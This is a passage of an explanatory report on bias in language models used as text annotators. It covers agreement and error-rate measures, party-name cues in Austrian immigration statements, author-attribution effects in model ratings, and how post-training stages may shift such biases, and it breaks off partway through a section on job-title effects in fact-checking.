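# Bias in language models' labels for political and scientific text, and whether automated annotators amplify it

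## How language models label text and how bias in labels is measured

Text annotation, or labelling, means giving a text a category or a score, such as "hateful", "against" or "7 out of 10 on a left–right scale". Social scientists label speeches and news articles to count and compare them. Platforms label posts to find the ones that break their rules, and government offices have begun to label documents such as grant descriptions. For a long time people did this work by hand, or labelled a few thousand examples to train a smaller program to label the rest. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can label texts from a written instruction alone.

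Language models sometimes label text wrongly, and the errors may follow a pattern. If a model flags harmless posts more often when they are in a certain dialect, or rates the same sentence as more hostile when a party's name precedes it, its labels are biased. Human labellers have biases of this kind too, so a model's bias should be measured both on its own and against the labels people would have given. An automated step amplifies bias if the bias is larger after the step than before it.

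### From instruction to label

A researcher might want to know whether tweets support or oppose Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The researcher's program sends the model one tweet, along with an instruction that describes the task, defines the categories and lists the permitted answers: positive, negative or neutral. The program stores the model's label in a table, then sends the next tweet in a new request so that earlier tweets cannot affect later labels.

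What happens inside the model is a prediction. A language model estimates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, given everything in front of it. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare it to a very large logistic regression. The probability of a token t is

P(t) = exp(w_t · h) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h)

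where h is a long list of numbers that the model computes from the whole input, w_t is a list of learned weights for the token t, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. If "negative" gets the highest probability, "negative" is the likely output. Fang and colleagues warn that the most probable continuation need not be the correct label. The formula also makes it plain why bias can enter so easily. The tweet's argument goes into h, but so do the speaker's name, the spelling and the swearwords, and nothing in the procedure confines the model to the property the researcher asked about. A detail that may move the label although it is not what the labeller was asked to judge is a cue. A surface feature that the model uses in place of the property itself is a shortcut.

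Researchers can adjust the model's temperature, its output format and the prompt. Temperature controls randomness. At 0 the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and at higher values it gives less probable answers more often. Structured output forces the reply into a fixed format, such as a whole number from 0 to 2. Without it, the model may write "two" or a paragraph of reasoning. The instruction can be given alone, which is called zero-shot labelling, or with a few solved examples, which can affect performance considerably. Li and Conrad (2024), in *Advancing Annotation of Stance in Social Media Posts*, tested models of that time on tweets about adding a citizenship question to the US census. With two solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B's score for detecting opposition rose from 0.58 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

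### Why the practice spread

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) made machine labelling popular, though later models have long overtaken the one it tested, gpt-3.5-turbo. In spring 2023, Gilardi and colleagues gave the same tasks, in the same words, to the model and to workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, using 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included judging relevance, topic and stance (whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a named target). ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowdworkers. Each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the price of a crowdworker's label.

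Accuracy in that comparison meant agreement with trained annotators, who were political science students, on texts that two of them had labeled the same way. The result therefore shows that the model matched the students' labels more often than the crowdworkers did. It cannot reveal a bias that the students and the model shared, and it excludes the texts on which the students disagreed. Gilardi and colleagues also reported that two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time at the default temperature and 97% at a low one, compared with 79% for pairs of trained annotators and 56% for pairs of crowdworkers. Those figures measure consistency, which would be high even if the model made the same mistakes in both runs.

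Social scientists' use of language models still grew quickly. *Depth and Autonomy* (2025) describes an August 2025 search of a large journal index that returned 955 social science records since 2023 mentioning language models, though some of those articles only study the models or never use them. Checking of the models' labels grew more slowly. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on machine labelling in computational social science. Many recommended it without rigorous validation, eight advised against it, and only four raised the concern that wrong labels might distort statistical conclusions.

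Language models appeal to platforms because they label content quickly. Pinterest uses one to estimate daily what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the model made labelling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review, at comparable quality. Pinterest could seldom afford these estimates when people did the labelling.

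### Random error, bias and agreement scores

When a tired coder misreads one post as too hostile and the next as too friendly, the errors are random and roughly cancel over many posts. Biased errors don't cancel because they lean in one direction. Fang and colleagues give a small example in which a model and human experts scored how specific ten students' study goals were, from 0 to 2. The scores matched for three students, and the model's score was one point too high for the other seven. The model's written reasons suggest that it was also crediting goals for being measurable and actionable.

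The usual summary of such a comparison is an agreement score. Plain accuracy, the share of labels that match, misleads when a category is rare, because a labeller who never uses the category will still be right nearly every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of labellers and to ordered scales:

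alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the ten students, the average squared difference between the model's scores and the experts' is 0.7. Pairing all twenty scores at random would give 0.9. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.7/0.9, or 0.22, which is poor. After rewriting the instruction several times, the researchers reached an alpha of 0.89.

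Alpha does not, however, show the direction of errors. Seven scores that are each one point too high would produce the same observed disagreement as a mixture of scores one point too high and one point too low. Alpha also doesn't show whether errors affect one group of writers more than another, which matters when measuring bias between groups. A uniform bias can be fairly harmless for comparisons. In simulated data where the true slope between two variables was 0.50, Fang and colleagues raised every score by a point, which made the average wrong, but they still recovered a slope of 0.49. Random noise reduced the slope to 0.29. Bias is a bigger problem for comparisons when it is stronger for some texts than for others.

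Some disagreement between models and people also comes from the task itself. Li and Conrad had ten people judge each of their census tweets and found that models tended to differ from the human label where the ten disagreed among themselves. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to measure this effect. They give the model's instructions to two new human annotators and treat errors that both the people and the model make as partly caused by the task. If the people and the model are each one step off on 10% of texts, half of the model's errors are attributed to ambiguity in the task. This is a sensible way to find out whether a better model would help, but it is less suited to studying bias because a prejudice shared by people and the model would also be counted as ambiguity.

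### Error rates and the labelled share

Two rates describe a yes-or-no labeller better than any single score. The false positive rate is the share of texts without a property that get the label anyway. The false negative rate is the share of texts with the property that fail to get it. Together with prevalence, the share of texts that really have the property, they fix how many texts end up with the label:

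labelled share = prevalence × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

The first term counts the correct labels and the second counts the mistaken ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) states the same relation in medical-testing terms and traces the estimator built on it to a 1978 article by Rogan and Gladen. Statisticians can also invert the relation to correct a total if they know the error rates from a hand-labelled sample.

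A labeller can flag the right number of hateful posts even when some of its labels are wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and the labeller has a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 160 of the hateful posts and 40 of the 800 others. The total of 200 is correct, but one in five flagged posts is not hateful.

When a property is rare, false positives can outnumber true positives even if the labeller seldom errs. Dobi and colleagues work through a case where 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Among 100,000 views there are 100 true violations. A labeller with a 10% false negative rate finds 90 of them and also flags about 100 harmless views. The measured rate is nearly double the real one, and about half the flags are false, although the labeller errs on only roughly one view in a thousand. Pinterest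 therefore tunes its instructions mainly to keep false positives down.

The same arithmetic can make two groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose 2% of posts from each group are hateful and the model misses a fifth of these in each group. If it wrongly flags 6% of harmless posts from the first group and 3% from the second, it will label about 7.5% of the first group's posts hateful and 4.5% of the second's. A reader who saw only these totals would wrongly conclude that the first group posts far more hate.

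### Matched-text tests

Unlike an error rate, a matched-text test doesn't require anyone to decide which labels are right. The researcher has the model label each text twice, once with a cue and once without it or with a different one. The matched-text gap is the difference between the two versions in the share of texts that get the label, or in the average score. Since the rest of the text is identical, the cue must account for any reliable gap.

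A model can label the same text differently from one run to the next. In the 2023 experiment, ChatGPT gave a different answer on about 9% of repeat runs at the default temperature. A careful test therefore also reruns the unaltered texts to measure how many labels flip by chance. It should also count individual flips, since changes in opposite directions can cancel and leave an average gap of zero.

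A matched-text test shows that a cue changed the label, but not which of the two labels was better. A first name is not evidence of whether a sentence is hateful, so labels that change with the name are hard to defend. A party's name in front of a vague sentence about immigration, however, may be evidence of what the speaker meant. Whether the labeller should use it depends on whether the task is to judge the sentence or the speaker.

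### Bias in the reference labels

Researchers check a machine's labels against human labels, called reference labels or the gold standard. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) tested how far annotators' politics and political knowledge affect these labels. They ran a preregistered experiment (with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance) in the Netherlands in 2022 and repeated it in the United States in 2023 without a new registration. Each experiment had about 2,000 participants.

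Participants read short statements on four issues and said what position the speaker took. Some saw a clear statement, such as that immigration "should be made harder", while others saw a vague one, such as that "many immigrants are coming this way". The speaker, chosen at random, was either a named party or just "X". This design builds on an Austrian experiment in which party names had swayed coders.

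Contrary to the main hypothesis, people ideologically far from a party labelled its statements about as correctly as people close to it. With vague sentences, ideological distance had effects of roughly five to ten percentage points, but these ran in opposite directions in the two countries and depended on whether the researchers counted an implied position as a position. Participants who knew more about politics were correct more often in the Netherlands but less often in the United States. The article's discussion section describes a clear effect of knowledge on vague sentences, but the tests did not support that hypothesis overall. The results support little more than the abstract's statement that ideology or knowledge "can interfere" with judgement. Vagueness itself had a much larger effect, as most participants read a position into sentences that stated none (about 85% with the party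 named and 80% with it hidden).

Annotators' beliefs matter more when they label toxicity. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts, then measured their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57), as did more conservative people (−0.44). These are large effects for research of this kind. The results were much weaker for posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The correlation between racist beliefs and rating these posts as racist was only 0.09, and Black and white participants did not differ in how offensive they found them. In a second study, closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of them vulgar. Conservatives in that study rated the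 dialect posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

The two experiments probably produced different results because the annotators were asked different questions. Van der Velden's team asked what position a sentence expressed, which is evident when the sentence is clear. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal perceptions and did not define toxicity, so annotators' beliefs had more room to affect their answers. Many of the labels that platforms and researchers want, especially "hateful", are closer to these toxicity judgments. When a model disagrees with reference labels of this sort, the model, the human annotators, or both may be biased.

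### Three baselines for amplification

To say that a machine amplifies bias is to compare it with something, and researchers make three different comparisons under that one word.

The most direct way to measure bias in machine labels is to compare them with human labels for the same texts. For tasks where the labeller must predict how members of a group would judge a text, *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) splits the prediction into the group's actual view, a bias from having the wrong people in mind, a bias in how the labeller processes the information it has, and random noise. For example, an older person guessing what young people think of a slang word may think only of a few relatives and also find the word irritating. The paper argues that when people judge outsiders, these two biases tend to push in the same direction, so the total error is larger than either would cause alone. A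 model's biases are supposedly more stable and easier to modify. But stability has a drawback. When fifty coders with different politics label texts, their errors partly offset one another, which doesn't happen when one model labels every text.

A second comparison is between a trained classifier's output and the labels it learned from. These classifiers are smaller, cheaper models that learn from a set of labels and then run on a whole platform or archive. If the training labels wrongly flag one group twice as often as another, the classifier might copy that ratio, reduce it or increase it. Van der Velden's article repeats a common claim that an algorithm trained on biased data will reproduce the bias and often worsen it, but the experiment did not train one. Sap and colleagues did a pilot check on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated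 slightly more with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17), though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. This suggests whose views the scores resemble, but it doesn't test amplification, because that would require the labels the scorer was trained on.

The third baseline is the truth, and it is compared with the published finding or decision that rests on the labels. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records to test whether a drug causes a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0. A labeller who was right 85% of the time and erred at random produced an estimate of 0.62. A second was right 94% of the time but missed a quarter of the side effects among treated patients and almost none among the others, which gave 0.37. A third, equally accurate, missed them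 mostly among untreated patients and gave 1.43. The two more accurate labellers produced estimates further from the true effect, one too low and one too high, because their errors depended on whether the patient had been treated.

Outside simulations, the truth is seldom known. When Yang and Wang had eight language models re-score essays from a real trial of a literacy programme, the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 using the original human graders' scores. The human figure is also an estimate, so the gap measures how far the models' results differ from the human graders' and only presumably how far they are from the truth.

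Even with a fixed baseline, whether a model is found to amplify bias can depend on the measure. Suppose people wrongly flag 10% of harmless posts from group A and 5% from group B, and a model that replaces them wrongly flags 6% and 3%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3, but group A's rate is still twice group B's.

| Labeller | Harmless posts flagged, group A | Harmless posts flagged, group B | Gap | Ratio |
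|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 2 to 1 |
| Model | 6% | 3% | 3 points | 2 to 1 |

The model wrongly flags 6% of harmless posts from group A and 3% from group B, compared with 10% and 5% for staff. Bias has shrunk if it is measured by the gap between the groups, which has fallen from five percentage points to three. The ratio is unchanged, and a harmless post from group A is still twice as likely to be flagged as one from group B. The number of extra posts wrongly flagged from group A may even grow, because a cheap labeller is given more posts to check. If staff could check 1,000 harmless posts from each group in a day, they would wrongly flag 100 from group A and 50 from group B. A model that checks 10,000 from each would wrongly flag 600 and 300, raising group A's excess from 50 posts a day to 300.

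## Party names attached to Austrian immigration statements

The Dutch and American experiments on vague statements built on an earlier one in Austria. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration and integration from Austrian election manifestos of 1986 to 2013. The coders labelled each statement as positive, negative, or neutral or unclear towards immigration and multiculturalism. The researchers removed the original party names, then randomly assigned whether a coder saw each statement with no party name or with one of four: the Greens on the left, the Social Democrats (SPÖ) on the centre left, the People's Party (ÖVP) on the centre right, or the Freedom Party (FPÖ) on the far right.

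Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, later gave the same statements and instructions to four language models. The two experiments allow a direct comparison of how much a party name affects the labels that people and models give, though the comparison needs more care than it seems to.

### One statement in five versions

One of the statements reads as follows, first without a party and then with the FPÖ's name:

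- "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy."
- "We Freedomites stand for a modern and objective immigration policy."

The other versions say "We Greens", "We Social Democrats" and "We Christian Democrats". The list of original German statements in Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's online appendix shows that this sentence came from the Greens, so anyone who read it under the FPÖ's name saw it attributed to the wrong party.

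Each coder saw each statement once, in a single version, because someone who had already read the Green version could hardly judge the FPÖ version afresh. Language models given each text in a new request don't have this problem, so Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran a full matched-text test in which each model labeled all 200 statements in all five versions. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which newer models have since surpassed. They set the temperature to 0, repeated everything ten times and kept the most frequent label. This produced 4,000 final labels, compared with 2,000 from people.

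### How far the labels moved

People labelled statements positive more often when the statements carried the Greens' name and negative more often when they carried the FPÖ's. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect on the labels.

Party names shifted the models' labels in the same directions, and the centrist parties' names shifted them too. The Greens' name raised the share of positive labels by 13.9 percentage points, and the SPÖ's name raised it by 6.7. The FPÖ's name raised the share of negative labels by 17.2 points and lowered the share of positive labels by 15.9. The ÖVP's name made labels slightly more negative; the published coefficients imply a change of about two points, which is statistically significant only when the analysis allows for differences between the statements.

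Much of this movement came from statements that a model had labelled neutral without a party name. When the SPÖ's name was added, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative, while people's labels moved about equally in both directions. When a statement had already been labelled negative without a name, the models labelled it negative nearly every time with the FPÖ's name added, compared with 80% of the time for people. Some of that last difference is due to consistency alone, because each model's labels are compared with its own, while the two versions of a statement always went to different human coders, who might have disagreed anyway.

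The party name also affected how well the models agreed with the human coders. GPT-4o's agreement with them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68 for statements carrying the SPÖ's name and 0.37 for those carrying the FPÖ's. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.67 as poor. A researcher who checked GPT-4o only on Social Democratic texts would have found its labels just about usable, but its agreement with people would have been much lower on far-right texts. The Llama models' agreement with people was similar for all party names, but no model averaged above 0.56.

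Human coders are also an imperfect standard. One statement, shown without a party name, proposed an annual assessment of how many immigrants Austria needs and with what qualifications. The models labeled it neutral, but people labeled it negative. Vallejo Vera and Driggers suggest this may be because Austrians had heard such language from opponents of immigration, in which case the coders used their knowledge of politics even when no party was named.

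### Were the models more sensitive than people?

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names affected the models' labels more than people's, but the regression coefficients alone don't establish this, because the comparison depends on whether the regression allows for differences between statements. When it does, the Greens' name has a coefficient of 2.37 for the models and 0.96 for people, and the FPÖ's name has coefficients of −2.93 and −0.75. Without that allowance, the same labels give coefficients of 0.56 and −0.72 for the models, both smaller in magnitude than the human ones.

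The trouble lies in the method, ordered logistic regression (ordered logit). It supposes that a statement has a hidden score for how favourable it sounds, and that the coder answers "positive" once the score passes a threshold. The probability of a positive label is

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(c − b − s))

where c is the threshold, b is the push from the party name and s is the statement's own leaning. Nobody can observe the hidden score, so it has no natural unit, and the regression in effect uses the leftover noise as its unit. If each statement gets its own term s, less noise is left over. The unit shrinks and b grows, although not one label has changed. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, warned that different amounts of leftover variation can make effects look different between groups when they are the same. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, extends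 the warning to regressions on a single sample that include different variables, which is how 0.56 can become 2.37.

Both regressions reported for people include statement terms, so the lower figure of 0.56 has no human counterpart and is no evidence that models are less sensitive. Comparing 2.37 with 0.96 is fairer but still unsafe. Ten people differ from one another in ways no regression captures, while a majority vote over ten nearly identical runs removes most of a model's wavering. The models' noise is probably smaller, and the same push would then produce a bigger coefficient. (The human coefficients are themselves a little uncertain, since an earlier version of the article gives 1.18 and −0.92 for what appears to be the same regression.)

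Changes in probability are easier to compare, but only if they refer to the same kind of statement. The earlier version, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), reports that the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 22 points for people and 45.6 for models. The formula reproduces the second figure: with c = 1.78, b = 2.19 and a statement that leans neither way (s = 0), the probability rises from 14% to 60%. Without the name, the models would label such a statement neutral about three times in four, which leaves room for a large increase in positive labels. In the human regression, the equivalent statement starts at about 48% positive, so the two figures describe different statements.

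The 13.9 points in the published article are closer to an average over all 200 statements, including many so clear that no party name would change the label. The online appendix of the original study reports how much the statements differed from one another, which makes it possible to calculate a matching human figure. The appendix uses probit, a model similar to logit, and gives a random-effects figure of 7.1, best read as the variance between statements when the residual variance is 1. Averaging over the statements then means dividing the coefficients by √(7.1 + 1), or about 2.85. The results are rough because they hold for one reference coder, but they are in the same unit as the models' figures.

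| Party name | Change in label | People (rough estimate) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | more positive | 9 points | 13.9 points |
| SPÖ | more positive | under 1 point | 6.7 points |
| ÖVP | more negative | under 1 point | about 2 points |
| FPÖ | more negative | 5 to 6 points | 17.2 points |

By this measure, the models were about three times as sensitive as people to the FPÖ's name, and clearly more sensitive to the SPÖ's. The difference for the Greens is about five points, but chance could explain much of it, because the human estimate alone has a margin of error of around three points either way. The ÖVP result is inconclusive, because an experiment with ten coders could easily have missed a two-point shift. If amplification means a larger shift than human coders show on the same texts, the models amplified the effect of the FPÖ's name, though by much less than the coefficients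 suggest.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers also report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o gave FPÖ statements a negative label about 25 percentage points more often than people did. That gap overstates the effect of the party name, because both models also rated anonymous statements more negatively than people did.

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in news articles. On strongly partisan topics, labels from zero-shot models and from people showed the same direction for the link between an article's sentiment and its perceived ideology, but the link looked stronger in the models' labels. Training the models on human labels reduced this exaggeration but didn't remove it.

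### Telling the models to ignore the party

When Vallejo Vera and Driggers reran the experiment with a prompt that told the models not to take the party into account, the party names still shifted the labels. For the Greens and the SPÖ, the shift towards "positive" was even larger than under the original prompt. Asking the models to answer as an average citizen, or as one with little political information, also increased the effect slightly. Raising the temperature gave mixed results and did not remove the effect.

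This also happens with cues other than party names. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and also ran a version that mentioned neither, so they could measure how far each answer was from the one the same model gave without that information. On a log-odds scale, GPT-4.1's average distance was 3.85. It rose to 4.64 when the model was told to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when it was asked what it would have decided without knowing them. The instructions reduced the average favouritism between groups, though not to zero. An instruction to ignore a cue can therefore make a model look fairer on average while moving its individual answers further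 from those it would give without the cue.

Deleting the cue works better, provided that the model receives the shortened text in a new request. When Christian and Mazor put a redacted version after the original in the same conversation, GPT-4.1's answers were still 7.25 away from its blind answers. For manifestos, deleting the cue means leaving out the party's name, as in the anonymous condition of the Austrian experiment. This removes the most obvious cue with almost no effort, but it won't hide every author, since a slogan or pet phrase can identify a party as surely as its name does.

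### When a party name is evidence

Vallejo Vera and Driggers attribute the effect to the models' training text. If the FPÖ's name often appears there near hostility to immigrants, a model will associate the two, and adding the name will shift the label in that direction. Party names should therefore matter most where the parties' positions are well known. To check this, Vallejo Vera and Driggers added the same party names to 200 statements on less divisive subjects from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases. The differences between the parties disappeared. With any party name, left or right, GPT-3.5's labels became somewhat more negative and GPT-4o's somewhat less negative.

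That result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two collections differ in more than how divisive they are, and GPT-4o gave too few positive labels in the second to repeat the analysis. The explanation also doesn't settle whether the effect is a bias, since knowing where a party stands is a learned association too. Vallejo Vera and Driggers acknowledge this with the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." This might be a promise of help from a left-wing party or a threat from a far-right one, so a reader who ignored the party would understand the sentence less well.

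Probability theory shows how much weight the name deserves. If a sentence's wording depends only on the speaker's stance, then

odds(negative | sentence, party) = odds(negative | party) × P(sentence | negative) / P(sentence | positive)

If nine in ten of a party's statements on immigration are negative, the odds that a given statement is negative start at 9 to 1. An ambiguous sentence, which supporters and opponents of immigration are equally likely to say, doesn't change those odds, so "negative" is right 90% of the time. A warm sentence that supporters are 100 times more likely to say lowers the odds to 9 to 100, or about an 8% chance that the statement is negative. The party should therefore decide the label when a sentence is ambiguous but hardly affect it when the sentence is clear.

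People seem to behave roughly as the formula describes. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer conclude that their coders relied on party names when a statement was ambiguous. The regressions in the appendix showed no significant difference in the effect of party names between clear and ambiguous statements. These findings are compatible because, in the formula, a party name shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every sentence but changes the label mainly when the sentence is near the boundary between labels.

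On this view, the models may have reacted to the SPÖ's name because they applied more knowledge than the coders did, since centrist parties also have positions on immigration. Their reaction to the FPÖ's name seems more excessive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were more likely than people to change a positive label to a neutral one when that name appeared, so the name was overriding the sentence's content. Even this could be justified, depending on how clear those sentences were and how often the FPÖ makes such statements, but neither study measured these things. The random names show how much weight a name receives, but not whether a true name would have made the label more accurate.

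Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, come closer to testing whether details about an author are good evidence of stance, because they used real information about real authors. They asked four open models, zero-shot, to judge the stance of tweets in four collections, with and without details such as the author's biography, which should raise accuracy if it is good evidence. With the biography included, the average score (macro-F1, on a scale to 100) rose by 2.7 points for American tweets about Covid-19 and by 1.5 for tweets about politicians and public issues. It fell by 1.4 for German tweets about Covid measures and by 4.0 for tweets about company mergers, where a biography provides little useful information. In the best of the four models, GPT-OSS-20B, adding the biography corrected between 7% and 14% of labels, depending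 on the collection, and changed between 7% and 10% from right to wrong.

For the German tweets, Beck and colleagues also added the author's affiliation, such as membership of the Green party, where the biography gave one. This brought no significant gain. Even on politicians' tweets, where party should help most, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell by 0.4 points, though there were only 240 of these tweets. One likely reason is that about 80% of the German tweets took no stance, and context about an author makes a model more likely to find one. When Beck and colleagues added a user's other tweets, the models tended to read a stance into neutral tweets. The most dependable addition was a short description of the topic being judged, which raised scores by 5.1 points on the politicians and public issues and 3.5 points on the mergers.

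These results weaken the defence of party cues but don't refute it. The reference labels record the stance of the tweet, not of its author, so a model that used a politician's party to guess their real opinion would be marked wrong whenever the tweet didn't express that opinion. Beck and colleagues do establish that these models are poor at distinguishing when background about an author bears on the text, since the information is often useful and the models misuse it nearly as often.

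Whether a party name should affect a label depends first on whether the task is to judge the speaker or the sentence. The Austrian coders had to say what stance "this statement" conveyed, so a sentence that conveys none should be labelled "neutral or unclear" whoever said it. If a machine's label for such a sentence changes with the party name, that is an error even if its guess about the party is right. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, makes a similar distinction for arguments. Who is speaking matters when a claim has to be taken on trust, but a judgement about the speaker shouldn't affect the score for the argument itself. Loi reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, still rated one identical argument very differently depending on which organisation's name was on it.

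Suppose the FPÖ softened its language on immigration and a political scientist wanted to measure the change. A model that associates the party's name with hostility would label some of the softer sentences negative, making the change look smaller than it was. The study would treat these labels as new evidence about the FPÖ, when they partly reflected the model's existing associations with the party. Researchers who compare parties, or follow one over time, should therefore remove party names before labelling. If they also want to know what the speakers meant, they can add the party afterwards as a separate variable with a stated weight.

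## Named speakers and authors, and the effect of post-training

A party's name can help a reader interpret a vague sentence about immigration, but it adds less to a paragraph that states its position outright. Language models still rate such paragraphs differently depending on who supposedly wrote them. Germani and Spitale (2025) measured this in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, using four models from late 2024 and early 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, a large Mistral model from France, and DeepSeek Reasoner from China.

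### The same paragraph with a different author

Germani and Spitale prompted each model to write 50 short paragraphs on each of 24 topics, asking for "the right position to hold". Eight topics were plainly political: Taiwan's sovereignty, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, LGBTQ+ rights, ethnic minority rights, labour rights, media freedom and the regulation of social media. Others were largely medical or scientific, such as nutrition, mental health, traditional medicine and the origin of Covid-19. Many were both, including lockdowns, vaccine mandates, healthcare systems and climate policy.

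All four models then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 paragraphs from 0 to 1. They did this ten times, once with no description of the author and once with each of nine descriptions: "a person", a person from the United States, France or China, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings.

When no author was named, the models' average agreement was above 90%, both with their own paragraphs and with one another's. Germani and Spitale take this as a sign that the models are less ideologically divided than their reputations suggest. The evidence is weak, because the models were rating positions that they or similar models had just produced as the right ones, and a leaning shared by all four would also lead to high agreement. The main exception was Taiwan, where DeepSeek's average agreement was 92% with its own paragraphs but 56% with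 Grok 2's.

Attributing the text to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek's ratings fell the most, by 6.2 percentage points across all topics and by far more on Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza taken together. Attributing the text to a language model made little difference.

| Model giving the rating | Author "from China", three international topics | Author an unnamed language model, all topics |
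|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points | −0.5 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points | −0.3 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not significant) | −0.9 points |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points | +0.6 points |

The penalty appeared for Covid policy and public health but not for the environment. DeepSeek's ratings fell sharply for paragraphs on media freedom when the author was Chinese, but not for paragraphs on health misinformation or platform regulation. On Gaza, DeepSeek's agreement was slightly higher for Chinese authors (by 1.2 points) and slightly lower for American authors.

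Germani and Spitale infer from individual cases that the models check a text against the position they associate with the author's country. DeepSeek rated its agreement with a paragraph supporting Taiwan's independence at 0.85 when "a person" had written it and at 0 when the person came from China, explaining that a Chinese author should follow the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a paragraph in favour of universal public healthcare at 0.95, but at 0 when its author was American, on the grounds that the text did not match the American system. The American example fits this explanation better than it fits a general prejudice against China. However, these are selected examples, and a model's written reason may not be what caused its rating. If the inference is right, the ratings reflect how likely such an author was to have written the text, although the prompt asked whether the model agreed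 with it.

The experiment had no human raters, so it can't show whether people would have reacted less strongly. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Spitale recommends using language models as "useful assistants, but never judges". The results support the narrower precaution of leaving out the author, as with party names, when only the text matters.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

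Germani and Spitale mention that the effect could come from associations in the text the models learned from, or from later training that rewards caution on sensitive subjects. Researchers need to compare versions of a model from different stages of its training to tell these origins apart.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in several steps. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on example conversations that pair requests with good replies. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the same request, where a human or machine has judged which is better. A common method, direct preference optimization, makes the better reply more probable relative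 to the worse one. Another method trains a separate reward model to score replies, then adjusts the language model until its replies score highly. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

Most companies release only the final model, but the Allen Institute for AI also publishes the intermediate versions of its OLMo models and the data and methods of its post-training recipe, Tülu 3. Outsiders can therefore see at which step a bias appears.

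### Job titles and party labels in fact-checking

AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, used these releases to study how a poster's job affects a model's verdict on a claim. They took claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated, such as one about Connecticut's share of slot-machine takings. They presented each as a social media post with a short invented profile. The poster might be a line cook or a warehouse lead in one version, and an accountant or a company vice-president in another. The prompt ended by asking whether the claim was true or false, and the measure was the probability of "False" as a share of the two permitted answers:

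p = P(False) / (P(True) + P(False))

The job gap is the difference in p between lower-status and higher-status posters of the same claim. A positive gap means the model leans further towards "False" when the poster has a lower-status job. AlDahoul and Zaki computed the gap on the probit scale, where 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points when the model is undecided. The figures below use that conversion rate, so they are close to the largest percentage-point difference each gap could represent.

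AlDahoul and Zaki compared base and final versions of six model families on 1,792 claims. Post-training also changes how models react to irrelevant details about a poster, such as star sign or favourite colour, sometimes by as much as it changes how they react to the poster's job. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore counted a change in the gap between jobs only if it was larger than the change for irrelevant details. They also required each model to show more doubt about a poster with two earlier posts rated false, which is a sensible reason for doubt. Google's Gemma 3 failed that check.

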